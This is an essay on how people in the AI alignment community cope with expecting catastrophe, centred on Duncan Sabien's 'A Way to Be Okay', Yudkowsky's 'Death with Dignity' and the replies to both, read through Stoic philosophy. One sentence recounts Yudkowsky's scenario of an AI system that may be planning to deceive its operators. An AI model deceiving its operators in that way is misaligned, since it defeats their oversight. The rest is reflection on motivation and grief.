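# Duncan Sabien's "A Way to Be Okay" and how people in AI alignment cope with expecting catastrophe

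## The "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 and the first replies

"A Way to Be Okay" is a short essay by Duncan Sabien on staying emotionally steady, and able to act, while thinking that artificial intelligence will probably destroy humanity. He published it in February 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of advanced AI. They worry most about alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. Many members think that if developers build systems far more capable than people before anyone has solved alignment, the result could be human extinction or something comparable. They call this "doom", and P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to it. By the time Sabien wrote, members had already had one loud argument about how people with a high P(doom) should live with it.

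Eliezer Yudkowsky started that argument on 1 April 2022 with a post written as an announcement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which works on alignment.

### Dignity, measured in bits

Yudkowsky thought survival very unlikely. MIRI had not solved alignment, and he saw nobody else on course to do so. In his sketch of how the end might go, researchers who study the insides of neural networks might, at best, enable someone at the AI company DeepMind to warn that a new system could be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do, and nobody would know. With rivals close behind, the project would go ahead. If DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

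A person who believes this has trouble finding a reason to work, since doubling a chance of roughly nothing leaves roughly nothing. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech that quotes the post, calls this "emotional underflow", after the computing error in which a number becomes too small for the machine to represent. Yudkowsky's remedy was to attach one's feelings to an attainable goal, helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. He thought humanity would die with more dignity if it had tried hard and some people had understood what was happening than if it had been oblivious. He counted MIRI's failed effort as adding dignity, because it would have been sadder to die wondering whether a serious attempt was all it took.

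He then measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a project that adds one bit doubles the odds. If the probability of survival is 1%, one bit raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. If it is 50%, one bit raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. Both projects add the same amount of dignity, although the first raises the probability of survival by about one percentage point and the second by nearly seventeen.

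This idea is based on an S-shaped curve of success against effort, almost flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. In log odds, the curve becomes a straight line, so work counts as much when success is very unlikely as it does anywhere else. The gains also add up, and seven bits would raise a 1% chance to about 56%. Yudkowsky granted that enough dignity would amount to survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

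One commenter who rejected most of his empirical claims still liked the unit, because optimists and pessimists can agree on it. For example, an advance might cut an optimist's P(doom) from 20% to 10% and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. In percentage points they seem to disagree badly about how much it helped, but in bits the optimist's estimate is about 1.2 and the pessimist's about 1.0.

Another commenter pointed out that anyone who maximises expected log odds will turn down some gambles that would raise the overall chance of survival. For example, a gamble with an even chance of yielding either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival averages 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the average of its log odds corresponds to only about 0.32%, so someone maximising dignity points would take the guaranteed 0.5%. Yudkowsky answered that the long-run aim is to maximise the absolute probability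 of survival, and that maximising log odds is a short-term rule for when the chances are tiny and more opportunities will follow. Similarly, a gambler who expects many more bets stakes only a fraction of the bankroll on each. On this reading, survival remains the goal, and dignity is a way of feeling rewarded while working towards it.

### Against the comforting assumption

Yudkowsky spent much of the post attacking a way people reason when the odds are very bad: if my scheme cannot work we are all dead anyway, so I may as well act as if it will. People who reason this way, he argued, rarely stop at one assumption. They meet the next unpleasant fact with another, and the probabilities multiply: after four assumptions that each have a one in five chance of being true, they are preparing for a world with a probability of 0.16%. He also thought that any rescue would probably come from a direction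 nobody had predicted, and that the people able to use it would be those who had kept track of the actual situation. He added that in a field this new and hostile, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has practically no chance, and that desperate schemes also do harm and take resources from sober work. He applied the same reasoning to lying and breaking one's ethical rules for the cause, which he thought would harm the world and still not save it.

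*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short restatement of the post, argues that changing one's goal is safer than changing one's beliefs. Beliefs are connected by inference, so a false one leads to others and worsens both predictions about AI and decisions. Replacing "survival" with "dignity" as the goal causes less distortion. It still causes some, which one of the first replies criticized.

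Yudkowsky gave little advice on how to feel. He regretted his planet's death, thought it beneath his dignity to pretend otherwise, and did not recommend serenity. He had worked hardest when the odds of survival looked closer to even, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and being a little kind to himself. He said that readers who needed to break down should do it in private or with a trusted friend.

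### How much of it was a joke

The post's date caused a good deal of confusion, which Yudkowsky had invited. Near the end, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then advises choosing which mental world to live in by working out what is true. Some readers took the post as a joke, some took it as MIRI policy, and at least one thought the answer would be a lie if Yudkowsky meant the rest.

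Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, endorsed. He explained that the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though "0%" was loose talk for a very low number. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share the pessimism or use the dignity frame. Five of them had answered a survey of Bensinger's the year before, putting the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger noted that five answers may misrepresent the staff, but they show that not everyone at MIRI thought survival was less than 5% likely. He later called the title a mistake.

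### The replies

A profane comment from a user called AI_WAIFU became a rallying cry. AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, making dignity the goal was emotionally the same as giving up, that nobody would fight as hard for it as for a wonderful future, and that the attitude would push people into "ineffective doomerism". Bensinger liked both the comment and the post. He thought each guarded against the other's failure, since Yudkowsky's frame helped keep people from losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU's helped keep them from losing the will to work. He thought people should try both and keep whichever worked for them.

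Jeffrey Ladish made the same complaint more fully and precisely in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say much the same on days other than April Fools' Day and took him seriously. Ladish granted, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to raise the log odds of survival, but objected to the mindset. A web search for "dying with dignity" brought up terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. Ladish thought these peaceful people, who had stopped fighting, were a poor model for someone with work to do.

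Ladish took the replacement from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind gains little by limiting the damage, and does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play for the case in which one of them arrives, however unlikely. Because the outs in life aren't known in advance, Ladish expected much of the effort to go into finding them: new alignment strategies, exceptionally able researchers, or ways of governing AI that buy time. A good player knows that most such games end in defeat but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over, so on this view hope is compatible with an honest forecast.

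It also comes close to the comforting assumption that Yudkowsky had warned against, as Ladish acknowledged. To separate the two, Ladish said that a person may work on one component that any success would need, even if the other components look unlikely, but may not pretend that a favourite scheme is sound. Commenters on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* doubted that people would keep to this distinction. They argued that nobody knows humanity's outs the way card players know theirs. Someone who thinks they have found the only out may feel entitled to do something drastic. A plan that does huge damage is far easier to devise than one that solves alignment, so a handful of such people could outweigh many others whom the essay had encouraged. Another reader imagined a hundred people playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way.

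Ladish replied that the greater danger was too few people trying to make good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky constantly said that every plan would fail. This was a single anecdote, and Ladish was unsure how large the effect was. Ladish was very confident only that the dignity frame was counterproductive for Ladish personally. In the frame's defense, one commenter suggested, in a psychological claim that was also untested, that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people can still tell which of two plans is more dignified, because they sense differences in dignity more finely than differences between tiny probabilities.

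TurnTrout, another LessWrong writer, argued that even if we probably are doomed, no theorem about ideal agents requires anyone to be glum about it. TurnTrout thought feelings were less like beliefs than like actions that are hard to control, so a person can keep the grim estimate and still cultivate whatever state makes them strong and happy. TurnTrout also argued that the estimate doesn't justify giving up. Gathering resources, building skills and training newcomers help in most of the worlds where we get a lucky break, so a good plan is much the same whether the world is probably doomed or hopeful.

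TurnTrout objected to dignity points with an analogy. Your mother is starving in a professionally secured vault, and you are not a burglar. You could look for "dignified" plans, which would work if the installers had botched the door, while telling yourself not to expect it to open. Or you could look for a way to get her out, while remembering how unlikely that is. TurnTrout expected the second search to find better plans, including better dignified ones. The idea comes from an older essay about trying to try, in which Yudkowsky argued that people who want only to do their best can persuade themselves almost at once that they have, while people who want the result keep going.

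This charge applies less to dignity points, because only a real change in humanity's odds of survival earns them. But nobody can measure those odds directly, and people usually award the points for their own work. TurnTrout also acknowledged that the advice in the reply describes what works for one person, and that readers who were having a hard time should not use it to beat themselves up.

By 13 April, alarm on the forum had prompted a calmer post, Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), which traced the alarm to Yudkowsky's pessimism and a run of impressive results from AI laboratories in the same two weeks. Ruby leaned towards Yudkowsky's forecast but stressed that the field had no consensus on P(doom), and urged people to work through the arguments before panicking. For ways to cope emotionally, Ruby pointed to Yudkowsky, TurnTrout and Ladish without choosing among them. Readers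 would each have to find their own way of living with the belief, provided it kept them in touch with reality. It was fine if coming to terms with the situation took months. Ruby also advised readers to take no rash action, to accept that they might have nothing to contribute yet, and to beware the unilateralist's curse. The curse is that when many people could each take an irreversible step alone, the one who most overrates the step tends to take it.

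The first piece of advice is hard for an outsider to follow. A self-described layperson replied that after years of reading the forum, they still could not judge which experts to trust. They took the prevailing view to be that they were going to die and ought to quit their job and borrow money for a degree in machine learning. Others told them that grants existed and that no such degree was necessary. One reply addressed the source of the distress, calling Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier, even among safety researchers close to the forum, and saying he was more confident than his record justified.

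### Distress and motivation

One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that they were going drinking. Another said they knew three people who had lost most of a day or more trying to get the post out of their heads. This commenter thought it was mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity on such a subject when so many readers treated Yudkowsky as an authority.

Other readers were encouraged. One had concluded that the experts had no idea what to do, decided to work on alignment, and set aside four days that month to see if they could make progress. A second said they could no longer leave the problem to specialists, and a third felt calmer because the post was frank. About a year later, a commenter guessed that most people who had entered the field since April 2022 had done so mainly because of this post. Another commenter thought that quite unlikely, and someone else had heard newcomers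 cite it more often than any other post. These reports all come from people who chose to comment, so they are not enough to tell whether the post drew more people into the field than it discouraged.

One reader, whom the post had brought to tears, asked for guidance on mental health, which none of the replies quite supplied. They guessed, without data, that the subject was hurting between 10% and 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", and that good guidance would therefore enable more work than it took to produce. They also suspected that such guidance would be too hard to work out to be worth much investment. A climate activist disagreed, writing that activist groups facing long odds had reduced burnout by treating mental health as a resource to maintain, and had found that the kind of hope that gets people to act does not depend on optimism.

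## Sabien's argument: judge yourself by effort, not outcome

Duncan Sabien published "A Way to Be Okay" on 19 February 2023. He wrote it in parallel with a companion essay by Gretta Duleba. Sabien (2018) introduced himself at a conference as curriculum director and chief operating officer of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on thinking clearly and acting effectively. By 2025 he was working for MIRI. This account relies on the essay's central passage, which Scammell and DivineMango quoted in the April 2023 update of their guide to coping resources, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. It also draws on summaries of the essay in that guide and in a weekly series that Rethink Priorities supported.

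Sabien asks readers to make two changes. The first is to base their identity on doing their best with the means and position they have. The second is to change their victory condition, his term for what must be true for someone to consider themselves successful. The new condition is "I did the best that I could throughout", again given their means and position. He concludes that for someone who makes both changes, dying or seeing the species end is still a very large and traumatic loss, but "it nevertheless can't quite cut at the core of you".

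Sabien's argument depends on both changes. If nobody solves alignment, someone who thinks of themselves as the person who will solve it finds out that they were not that person. Someone who takes pride in working hard but counts only survival as winning still expects to lose. A person who has made both changes can lose nearly everything in a disaster without having been wrong about who they are.

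Extinction would leave nobody to feel better or worse, so any comfort has to come beforehand. People who judge themselves by whether humanity survives won't know the result until the end, and those with a high P(doom) spend the years until then expecting a bad one. If they judge themselves by effort instead, they can check this week whether they are doing their best. Sabien still hedges the conclusion with the word "quite". In their guide, Scammell and DivineMango present a more ambitious ideal, a wellbeing that would last even if the probability of solving alignment fell to zero.

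### A project with a 2% chance

Suppose a researcher joins a project that has a 2% chance of success if she works carefully and a 1% chance if she works carelessly. If she is judged only by whether the project succeeds, she will fail 98% of the time even if she works carefully. Her failure would also be almost no evidence of how she worked. If you thought she was equally likely to be careful or careless, and then learned that the project had failed, you should still put the chance that she was careful at 49.7%.

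Even after twenty independent projects of this kind, the careful researcher has a 67% chance of having succeeded at none of them. An effort standard counts whether she did her best, so by that standard she succeeds on every project, while her careless colleague always fails.

Outcomes reveal even less about how any one person behaved when the outcome is humanity's survival, because everyone shares it. If a few strangers solve alignment, people who ignored the problem will have succeeded by the outcome standard just as much as people who worked on it for twenty years.

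The difference between 1% and 2% still matters, because it is a doubling, and it is the reason to work carefully. The researcher should keep using the odds to decide what to do, and use the effort standard only to judge herself afterwards. Sabien's measure differs from Yudkowsky's dignity points, which a person earns by actually raising humanity's log odds of survival. If she chose a promising approach and pursued it well, but it could never have worked, she may have earned no points, but she has met Sabien's victory condition.

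### The Stoic version

Scammell and DivineMango call the idea "Stoic-flavored". The Stoics, a school of Greek and later Roman philosophers, held that virtue is the only real good and is enough for a happy life.

Epictetus begins *The Handbook* by separating what is within our power, such as opinion, aim, desire and aversion, from what is not, such as body, property, reputation and office. He says that people who treat their property or reputation as their own will lament and blame gods and men, while those who claim only their opinions and aims can't be harmed, because nobody can take these away. When faced with something unpleasant, the student should ask whether it concerns anything within our power and, if not, be ready to say that it is nothing to them.

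The closest ancient parallel to the 2% project is the archer in Cicero's *De Finibus* (1931 translation). A Stoic speaker imagines a man aiming a spear or an arrow at a mark. The man's ultimate end is to do all he can to aim straight. Hitting the mark is "to be chosen" but not "to be desired". The speaker adds that a virtuous action is right from the moment it begins, whether or not the agent completes it successfully.

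Unlike this archer, ordinary archers want to hit the target, which is the purpose of archery. Klein (2014), in *Of Archery and Virtue*, contrasts the Stoic view with Aristotle's account of skills whose results depend partly on luck, such as medicine and navigation. On Aristotle's account, a doctor's job is to promote the patient's health as far as possible, and she can do that fully even when the patient has no chance of recovery. But the purpose of medicine is still health, and it is rational for her to want the patient to live. As Klein reads the Stoics, however, a fully rational doctor does everything in her power to cure the patient without desiring the cure, because desiring it would mean holding a false belief about what is good. She therefore has nothing to regret if the patient dies.

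Sabien is much closer to Aristotle's doctor. Like the Stoics, he wants people to judge themselves by their own conduct, but he never suggests that human extinction is a matter of indifference. This makes his advice easier to accept but also weaker. Epictetus told his students that they would suffer no harm at all, while Sabien says only that one part of them will mostly escape harm.

Carneades, a sceptic and leading ancient critic of the Stoics, argued that every skill has a goal outside itself, as medicine has health. If a skill is worth practising only for that goal, then aiming well seems a poor consolation once the goal is lost. According to Klein, the Stoics replied that for some skills, such as dancing, the goal is the performance itself. Epictetus compared Socrates at his trial, facing exile and poison, to a man playing ball who played in good form but was indifferent to the ball.

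Sabien can hardly use that reply, since people don't work on alignment for the beauty of the performance, but he doesn't need it. Carneades could embarrass the Stoics because they recognised only one final good, and he accused them of covertly adding a second. Sabien isn't offering a theory of happiness, so he can admit that he wants both to act well and for humanity to survive, and that he may get one without the other.

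### Effort is only partly under our control

The advice assumes that effort is up to us in a way that outcomes are not. The meaning of "up to us" is less clear than it seems, even in Epictetus. Living Stoicism (2023), a website on Stoic philosophy, compares English translations of his opening line and notes that "in our power", "control", "responsible for" and "up to us" don't mean the same thing. A later article, Living Stoicism (2024), takes Epictetus's phrase to cover only the faculty of rational choice.

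Effort is much broader than that. How long a researcher can concentrate depends on her sleep, her health, her temperament, her savings and whether her child is ill. Depression can affect even the will. Epictetus put the body among the things beyond our power, so a Stoic who measured virtue by hours at the desk would be making the mistake *The Handbook* warns against.

Sabien's wording partly answers this, because "the best that I could" depends on what a person had to work with. A researcher with influenza and three clear hours does her best if she uses those hours well, or if she recognises that she should be in bed. But if everything that held a person back counts as part of what they had to work with, including their reluctance to start, then whatever they did was the best they could do, and nobody can fail. Yudkowsky had warned of much the same thing in his essay on trying to try.

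One sensible approach is to excuse people for whatever they could not have changed by deciding to, and to hold them responsible for the rest. The line between the two is blurry, and people will sometimes draw it in the wrong place. Still, someone who can meet their own standard on most days is far better off than someone whose standard gives them a 98% chance of failure whatever they do.

### "My best" can have no limit

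I would expect this to be the more serious problem in practice.

An outcome has an end point, such as a finished paper or a recovered patient. Effort has none, because a person could always have done a little more, and "throughout" seems to rule out even one lapse. Basing one's identity on effort also makes each lapse more harmful. An anxious person whose sense of self is now safe from a disaster can still have it damaged by a wasted afternoon.

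Scammell and DivineMango warn that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. They say readers of some essays on heroic responsibility may crumble under more responsibility if they already feel overburdened. The same warning applies to a standard of always doing one's best.

The best reply is that doing one's best over ten years is very different from working as hard as possible on a given day. If exhaustion makes someone less useful, rest is part of doing their best. Anna Salamon, whose essay on emergencies appears in the same guide, argues that for most people AI is not the kind of emergency in which burning out now would help.

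Sabien gave similar advice in the 2018 workshop. He described suddenly noticing that he had eaten two rows of Oreos, and thinking that since he was a terrible person, he might as well eat the third. He recommended treating that moment as a good place to change course. He also advised against punishing the part of oneself that wants the Oreos, since it is trying to help but is miscalibrated. Someone who applied this to the victory condition would take a lapse as a reason to do the next thing well rather than conclude that they had already lost.

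This may not be enough for a scrupulous person, who still has to decide whether the rest was necessary. They can turn "rest is part of my best" into another duty and worry about resting badly. Nate Soares suggests a more radical approach in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays that the guide quotes. He seems to adopt the harshest outcome standard when he writes that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". But he concludes that, once we have learned from the past, we have no reason to torment ourselves with guilt. We need only look at the actions now available and take whichever seems most likely to lead to a good future. Sabien changes how people grade themselves, whereas Soares would have them stop grading themselves, which may well be safer advice for someone who feels accused by the word "best".

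### Sincere but useless work

A second researcher might sincerely work sixty hours a week on a project with no chance of helping anyone. If "best" means only working hard, she has won, even though she could have joined the project with the 2% chance and never looked into it.

The Stoics faced a similar problem. Cicero's speaker says that if all outcomes were indifferent, life would fall into confusion and wisdom would have no function. The Stoics therefore ranked health above disease and freedom from pain above pain, though they denied that any of these affects happiness. Likewise, the archer has to aim at the mark, not just draw the bow as hard as he can.

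So doing your "best" has to include choosing what to work on. A person does their best if they choose the action that looks most useful given the evidence they could reasonably have gathered, and then carry it out well. By this standard, the first researcher does her best even if her project achieves nothing, but the second doesn't because she never compared her options.

This repair means that people can't ignore results altogether, because results are evidence about whether a plan is any good. One failure is no surprise when a project had a 2% chance of success. But someone who gave each attempt an even chance would expect five failures in a row only about 3% of the time, so if that happened, doing their best would include doubting their estimate.

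It also makes the standard harder to apply. Alignment researchers disagree about which work is useful, so a person can rarely be sure that they chose well. They can know whether they looked for criticism and changed course when the evidence changed, which is probably as much certainty as they can get.

### Choosing what counts as success

A parent who believes AI will kill their children wants the children to live. People don't change what they care about by redefining victory, so telling this parent to define it as having done their best may sound like advice to stop caring or to pretend.

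The Stoics argued that virtue is the only good. If they were right, fear of losing anything else rests on a mistake, and someone who sees the mistake should be less afraid. Sabien cannot offer the parent this argument, because he agrees that the loss would be terrible.

Sabien can answer that the parent doesn't have to care any less about the children. His proposal concerns a separate judgment, about whether the parent has failed as a person, and most of us already judge other people's failures by effort. We don't call a surgeon a failure because a patient was beyond saving. Klein notes that Aristotle also thought we should praise and blame people only for what they can control. Sabien's readers have to apply to themselves a rule they already apply to others, which is easier than acquiring new values.

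Judging yourself by effort may still take practice. In the 2018 workshop, Sabien told the audience that learning about push-ups is very different from doing them, and that few people there would go home and do any. According to the summary in the Rethink Priorities series, the essay includes anecdotes, advice and examples meant to help readers capture the feeling, so he evidently did not expect the definition alone to be enough.

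Even with practice, the argument relieves only some of the distress. It should help most with the thought "I am failing", which troubles people who work on alignment and feel responsible for the result. It does little to ease the parent's dread of losing their children, because that dread was never a judgment on their own performance.

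## The companion essay and the reception from 2023

Gretta Duleba's companion essay, *Another Way to Be Okay* (2023), starts from the dread that Sabien's argument mostly does not address. She wrote it in collaboration with Sabien and posted it 22 minutes after his essay. In it, she describes herself as a mother of three who can barely breathe when she faces the thought that her children's lives might be cut short. Antioch University, where she earned her master's degree, lists her as a licensed marriage and family therapist. She later joined MIRI as its communications manager, and MIRI now lists her as Yudkowsky's executive assistant.

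She wrote for people who already expect some disaster, whether from AI, climate change or a pandemic, and she doesn't argue about whether they are right.

### Control and acceptance

Duleba begins with a nursery rhyme that resembles the Serenity Prayer. It advises looking for an ailment's remedy if there is one, and otherwise to "never mind it". She asks readers to sort their troubles into what they can control and what they can't, then act on the former and accept the latter. By acceptance she means seeing clearly how limited one's own role is, and grieving over it. She thinks any global disaster is mostly outside a person's control, since even a leading AI researcher won't save everyone alone. In her experience, people who can't accept this either keep trying to control what they can't and become anxious, or stay angry, or become depressed.

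The sorting is harder than it sounds in the rhyme, because people can influence many things they can't control. Suppose each of a thousand researchers could lower P(doom) by a hundredth of a percentage point. None of them controls the outcome, but together they could lower it by ten points, and that reduction wouldn't happen if they all decided the problem was out of their hands. Duleba leaves room for this by answering "Maybe!" when she considers whether a worried person should work on the problem directly. The sensible reading is that people should accept that they can't control the outcome but still treat their own contribution as something they can act on.

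### Grieving for a future

Duleba makes grief central, while Sabien's argument barely depends on it. She thinks people who face a big loss either grieve or numb themselves, and those who stay numb too long end up going through the motions. Most guides to grieving are about someone who has died, so they focus on memories and gratitude. Duleba wanted a way to grieve for something that hasn't happened yet, and she describes her own method step by step.

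She imagines in detail the future she used to expect, including what gave her joy about it, and reminds herself that it was only ever a prediction. Then she pictures the world she now believes in and looks for as many differences as she can. Most are bad, though a few may be a relief. She lets the anger, fear, sadness and despair build and subside. When they peak, she wonders whether she can bear them, and so far she always has. Afterwards she feels tired but clean, so she stretches, drinks some water, rests, and gets on with her life. She expects to do this many times for a large change of outlook, setting the grief aside in between.

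This is awkward for anyone who isn't sure which world they are in. A father whose P(doom) is 60% still gives his children a 40% chance of growing up. If he keeps rehearsing their deaths as though they were settled, he may come to feel surer of them than his evidence warrants. He has definitely lost his confidence that they would grow up, and he can grieve for that without treating their deaths as certain.

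One commenter denied that acceptance involves grief. They described it as a single step, in which you say all's well and carry on, and thought people could do this about anything with enough practice beforehand. They added that nobody should become so accepting that they stop acting. The commenter didn't think doom was inevitable, though, so they had less to accept than many of the readers Duleba had in mind.

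### Permission to do something else

Duleba also tells readers to keep striving. She advises them to pick achievable goals that stretch them a little and to improve their own corner of the world, because she says they will be glad they did whether or not the disaster comes. She explicitly gives them permission to work on something other than AI, and offers her own job as an example. She helps people with their relationships and sex lives, which does nothing about AI, but she hopes it makes the world a little more worth saving.

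Duleba differs from Sabien here. If doing your best includes choosing the most useful work, then under Sabien's standard a couples therapist who expects AI to kill everyone has to ask whether she should retrain, even though the standard allows for her means and position. Duleba's permission lets her stop asking. That is kinder to people who already feel they never do enough, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether they should work on alignment.

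Even so, the two essays are compatible, and one reader combined them into a list: setting a victory condition you can influence, accepting what you can't, and letting yourself grieve.

Duleba points out that dread is mostly about the months and years ahead, and that people can still have good minutes and hours in a bad year. She tells readers they are not bad for feeling joy. She also urges them to avoid isolation so they can take turns with others at falling apart and being strong.

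Duleba's last piece of advice is to be more like the grasshopper and less like the ant. In the fable, the ant stores food all summer, and the grasshopper starves because it doesn't. She expects so much upheaval that conventional career and retirement plans will be unreliable, so she suggests mixing work and play evenly from now on, instead of doing all the work first and hoping for a reward decades later.

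How far to take this advice depends on the odds. Suppose you could give up one good year now for two equally good years 30 years from now. The trade is worth making only if you have a better than even chance of being alive to enjoy them. If doom is the only thing that could prevent that, the trade is worth making at a P(doom) of 20% but not at 80%. Duleba suspects her advice is good whatever the odds, which is plausible for people who overwork but less so for people with no savings.

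### The speech

Duleba later reworked the essay as *For every ailment under the sun* for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering with songs and speeches. *What is Solstice?* (Speyer, 2024) calls it a holiday "designed by and for rationalists", meaning the community around LessWrong. In the new version, Duleba puts AI first among the dangers and introduces herself as working at MIRI, "one of the doomiest places around". She admits that sorting problems by control is "pretty hard". She replaces the grieving steps with a description of what happens when she lets the pain in. Her body can't sustain it at full strength for long, so it recedes, and she notices that her children still exist. She also adds "if you possibly can" to the advice to stop doing things you hate.

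Heninger, a Christian who worked at an AI safety office, attended the Berkeley Solstice in December 2023. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (2024), he objects that the organisers and speakers spread concern about AI by treating the danger as common knowledge instead of arguing that it is real, and he gives Duleba's talk as the clearest example. He guesses that the median P(doom) in the room was about 25%, compared with about 5% among AI researchers and 0.5% among forecasters. Duleba acknowledges in the talk that some of the audience "don't buy any of that". But she had told readers of the essay to skip it if they weren't worried, which people sitting in a hall can't easily do.

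Someone who had organised smaller Solstices replied to Heninger that preaching acceptance instead of striving would go against one of the event's core purposes. Duleba's speech recommends both acceptance and striving.

### Wellbeing and determination

Scammell and DivineMango sort the advice about facing doom into two groups in their guide, which first appeared in April 2022. The first, "Emotional Orientation & Wellbeing", includes Sabien's and Duleba's essays, along with others on avoiding burnout and keeping time for intellectual play. The second, "Determination & Decisiveness", contains writing meant to strengthen people's will to work on the problem. John Wentworth, for example, describes looking at a terrifying problem and wanting it because it is worthy of the effort.

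Scammell and DivineMango's division between wellbeing and determination is rough. They put Yudkowsky's post under wellbeing, though he gave little advice on how to feel, and TurnTrout's reply under determination, though much of it is about feelings.

The guide links to some demanding advice, including essays on heroic responsibility, the idea that you should hold yourself answerable for whatever happens, even when other people cause it. One commenter had been badly hurt by trying to take this seriously. Because terrible things kept happening, they had concluded that they must have evil intentions and be partly demonic. They thought such material didn't belong in a guide to mental health. Another commenter would have organized the guide by complaint, so that readers could look up what they were feeling and find a couple of posts about it.

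The wellbeing group also includes a much harsher diagnosis, "Here's the exit", posted in late 2022 by a writer called Valentine. He accepted that the danger from AI was real but claimed that most discussion of it on LessWrong was a kind of addiction, in which people used intense thought to avoid a pain they felt in their bodies. He argued that if your body is in emergency mode but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are "living in a mental hallucination". His remedy was to "land on earth and get sober" by pausing when thoughts about AI come up, noticing your feet and your breathing, feeling whatever is there for a few seconds, and then carrying on.

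Duleba also wants people to feel their fear, but she thinks they are afraid of losing a future, so she has them picture that future in detail. Valentine thought the fear came from an older pain that had become attached to AI, and he wanted people to feel it without telling themselves any story about it.

A commenter challenged his test with an example. You are locked in a room with a five-digit combination lock on the door, and you will die of thirst in a few days. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one second each takes nearly 28 hours. Your survival doesn't depend on any particular minute, but you should start soon. Someone else answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help you try the combinations. That seems right, and it supports Valentine's narrower point that panic is a poor response to a slow problem. But it doesn't show that the fear is really about something else, since people can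 react unhelpfully to a danger they see clearly.

Some readers said Valentine had described them exactly. Others expected AI to wipe out humanity but did not recognise themselves in the post at all. One commenter, who already limited their exposure to the subject for their health, said even skimming the post left them feeling awful and helpless.

### Giving up the struggle, or getting angry

In the spring of 2023, Johannes Mayer wrote on LessWrong that Yudkowsky and Sabien had both redefined success as making as much progress as possible towards a good outcome. This describes Yudkowsky better than Sabien, who asks only whether people did their best. Mayer found the strategy valuable but thought it missed something basic. Mayer argued that a person can keep the original goal and still be at peace, by no longer wanting the doom to go away and no longer grasping at hope. Only the feelings need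 to change, and Mayer kept reasoning about how to prevent the catastrophe and working on it.

Mayer's instructions are thin. Mayer admitted to explaining the method badly, attributed the ability to use it to meditation practice, and suggested that some readers might manage it if they simply tried to give up the struggle. On 30 April 2023 Mayer added that thoughts of doom still came regularly but had lost almost all their power to hurt. That is encouraging, but it is one person's report after a short time.

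One commenter agreed that calm could be healthy but thought anger could be too. As a parent, they wanted to protect their children by almost any means. As a researcher, they felt more motivated when they could join with other furious people than when they despaired alone. They also thought moral outrage might stigmatize dangerous technologies and so slow their development. They conceded that outrage makes people more tribal and less careful with evidence, and can lead to violence.

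Mayer replied that angry people should check whether their reasons would convince a neutral listener, and worried about recruiting crowds who were outraged but couldn't explain why. The commenter answered that the public distrusts calm warnings, because anyone who really believed them would be angrier. Neither had evidence about which approach persuades more people.

Duleba's essay suggests a way to separate the private question from the public one. She lists anger among the feelings to allow while grieving, but warns that people who stay angry about what they can't control damage their health. If anger helps someone campaign for a law, for example, it is directed at something they can act on, so her warning applies less.

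### Readers and votes

One reader posted the same comment under both Sabien's and Duleba's essays. The reader thought a version of the thesis was true but that people could become okay only through practice, and wrote, "I am still not okay." They envied their wife, who as far as they knew had no idea that anyone believed these things. They resented AI researchers, the culture of LessWrong, and certain founders of MIRI for their "declarations of defeat". They meant to leave the site, and advised anyone who wasn't going to solve alignment to consider leaving too.

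Duleba told the reader to do whatever they needed to take care of themselves. She guessed that they hadn't told their wife how distressed they were, for fear of distressing her too. She hoped they had someone to talk to who already knew about the danger and might be further along in accepting it. Leaving the forum is consistent with her permission to work on other things, but it would only stop new reminders, and the reader would still hold the belief. By 2025, Ruby, too, thought the advice of 2022 was "not really a full answer", as *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* put it.

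Other readers were grateful. One still reread Duleba's essay periodically, and asked whether any online support groups existed for people with this particular trouble.

All these comments come from a self-selected group of people who read a forum full of arguments about doom, opened a post on coping with it, and chose to reply. The group probably excludes readers whom the essays helped so much that they stopped thinking about the subject, and readers who left in distress without commenting. The comments show that both kinds of reaction occurred, but not how common either was.

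The votes are broader evidence but less informative. By July 2026 Sabien's essay had 117 points and Scammell and DivineMango's guide had 271, and by August 2026 Duleba's essay had 114. Established members' votes can carry more weight, so the points don't show how many people voted, and a vote doesn't show whether the reader felt any better.

Sabien's essay did poorly in LessWrong's review of 2023, in which members voted on the year's best posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, members had written 6,264 posts that year and nominated 662 of them, and 408 people voted. The final ranking has 214 entries, and "A Way To Be Okay" is fourth from the bottom. Mayer's post is 171st, and Duleba's essay isn't on the list. Voters ranked another of Sabien's essays fourth and the essay on intellectual play from Scammell and DivineMango's list seventh, so they had nothing against him or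 writing on wellbeing. An essay can help a few frightened people a great deal without being one of the year's best posts.

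## Later advice, and the evidence on whether it helps

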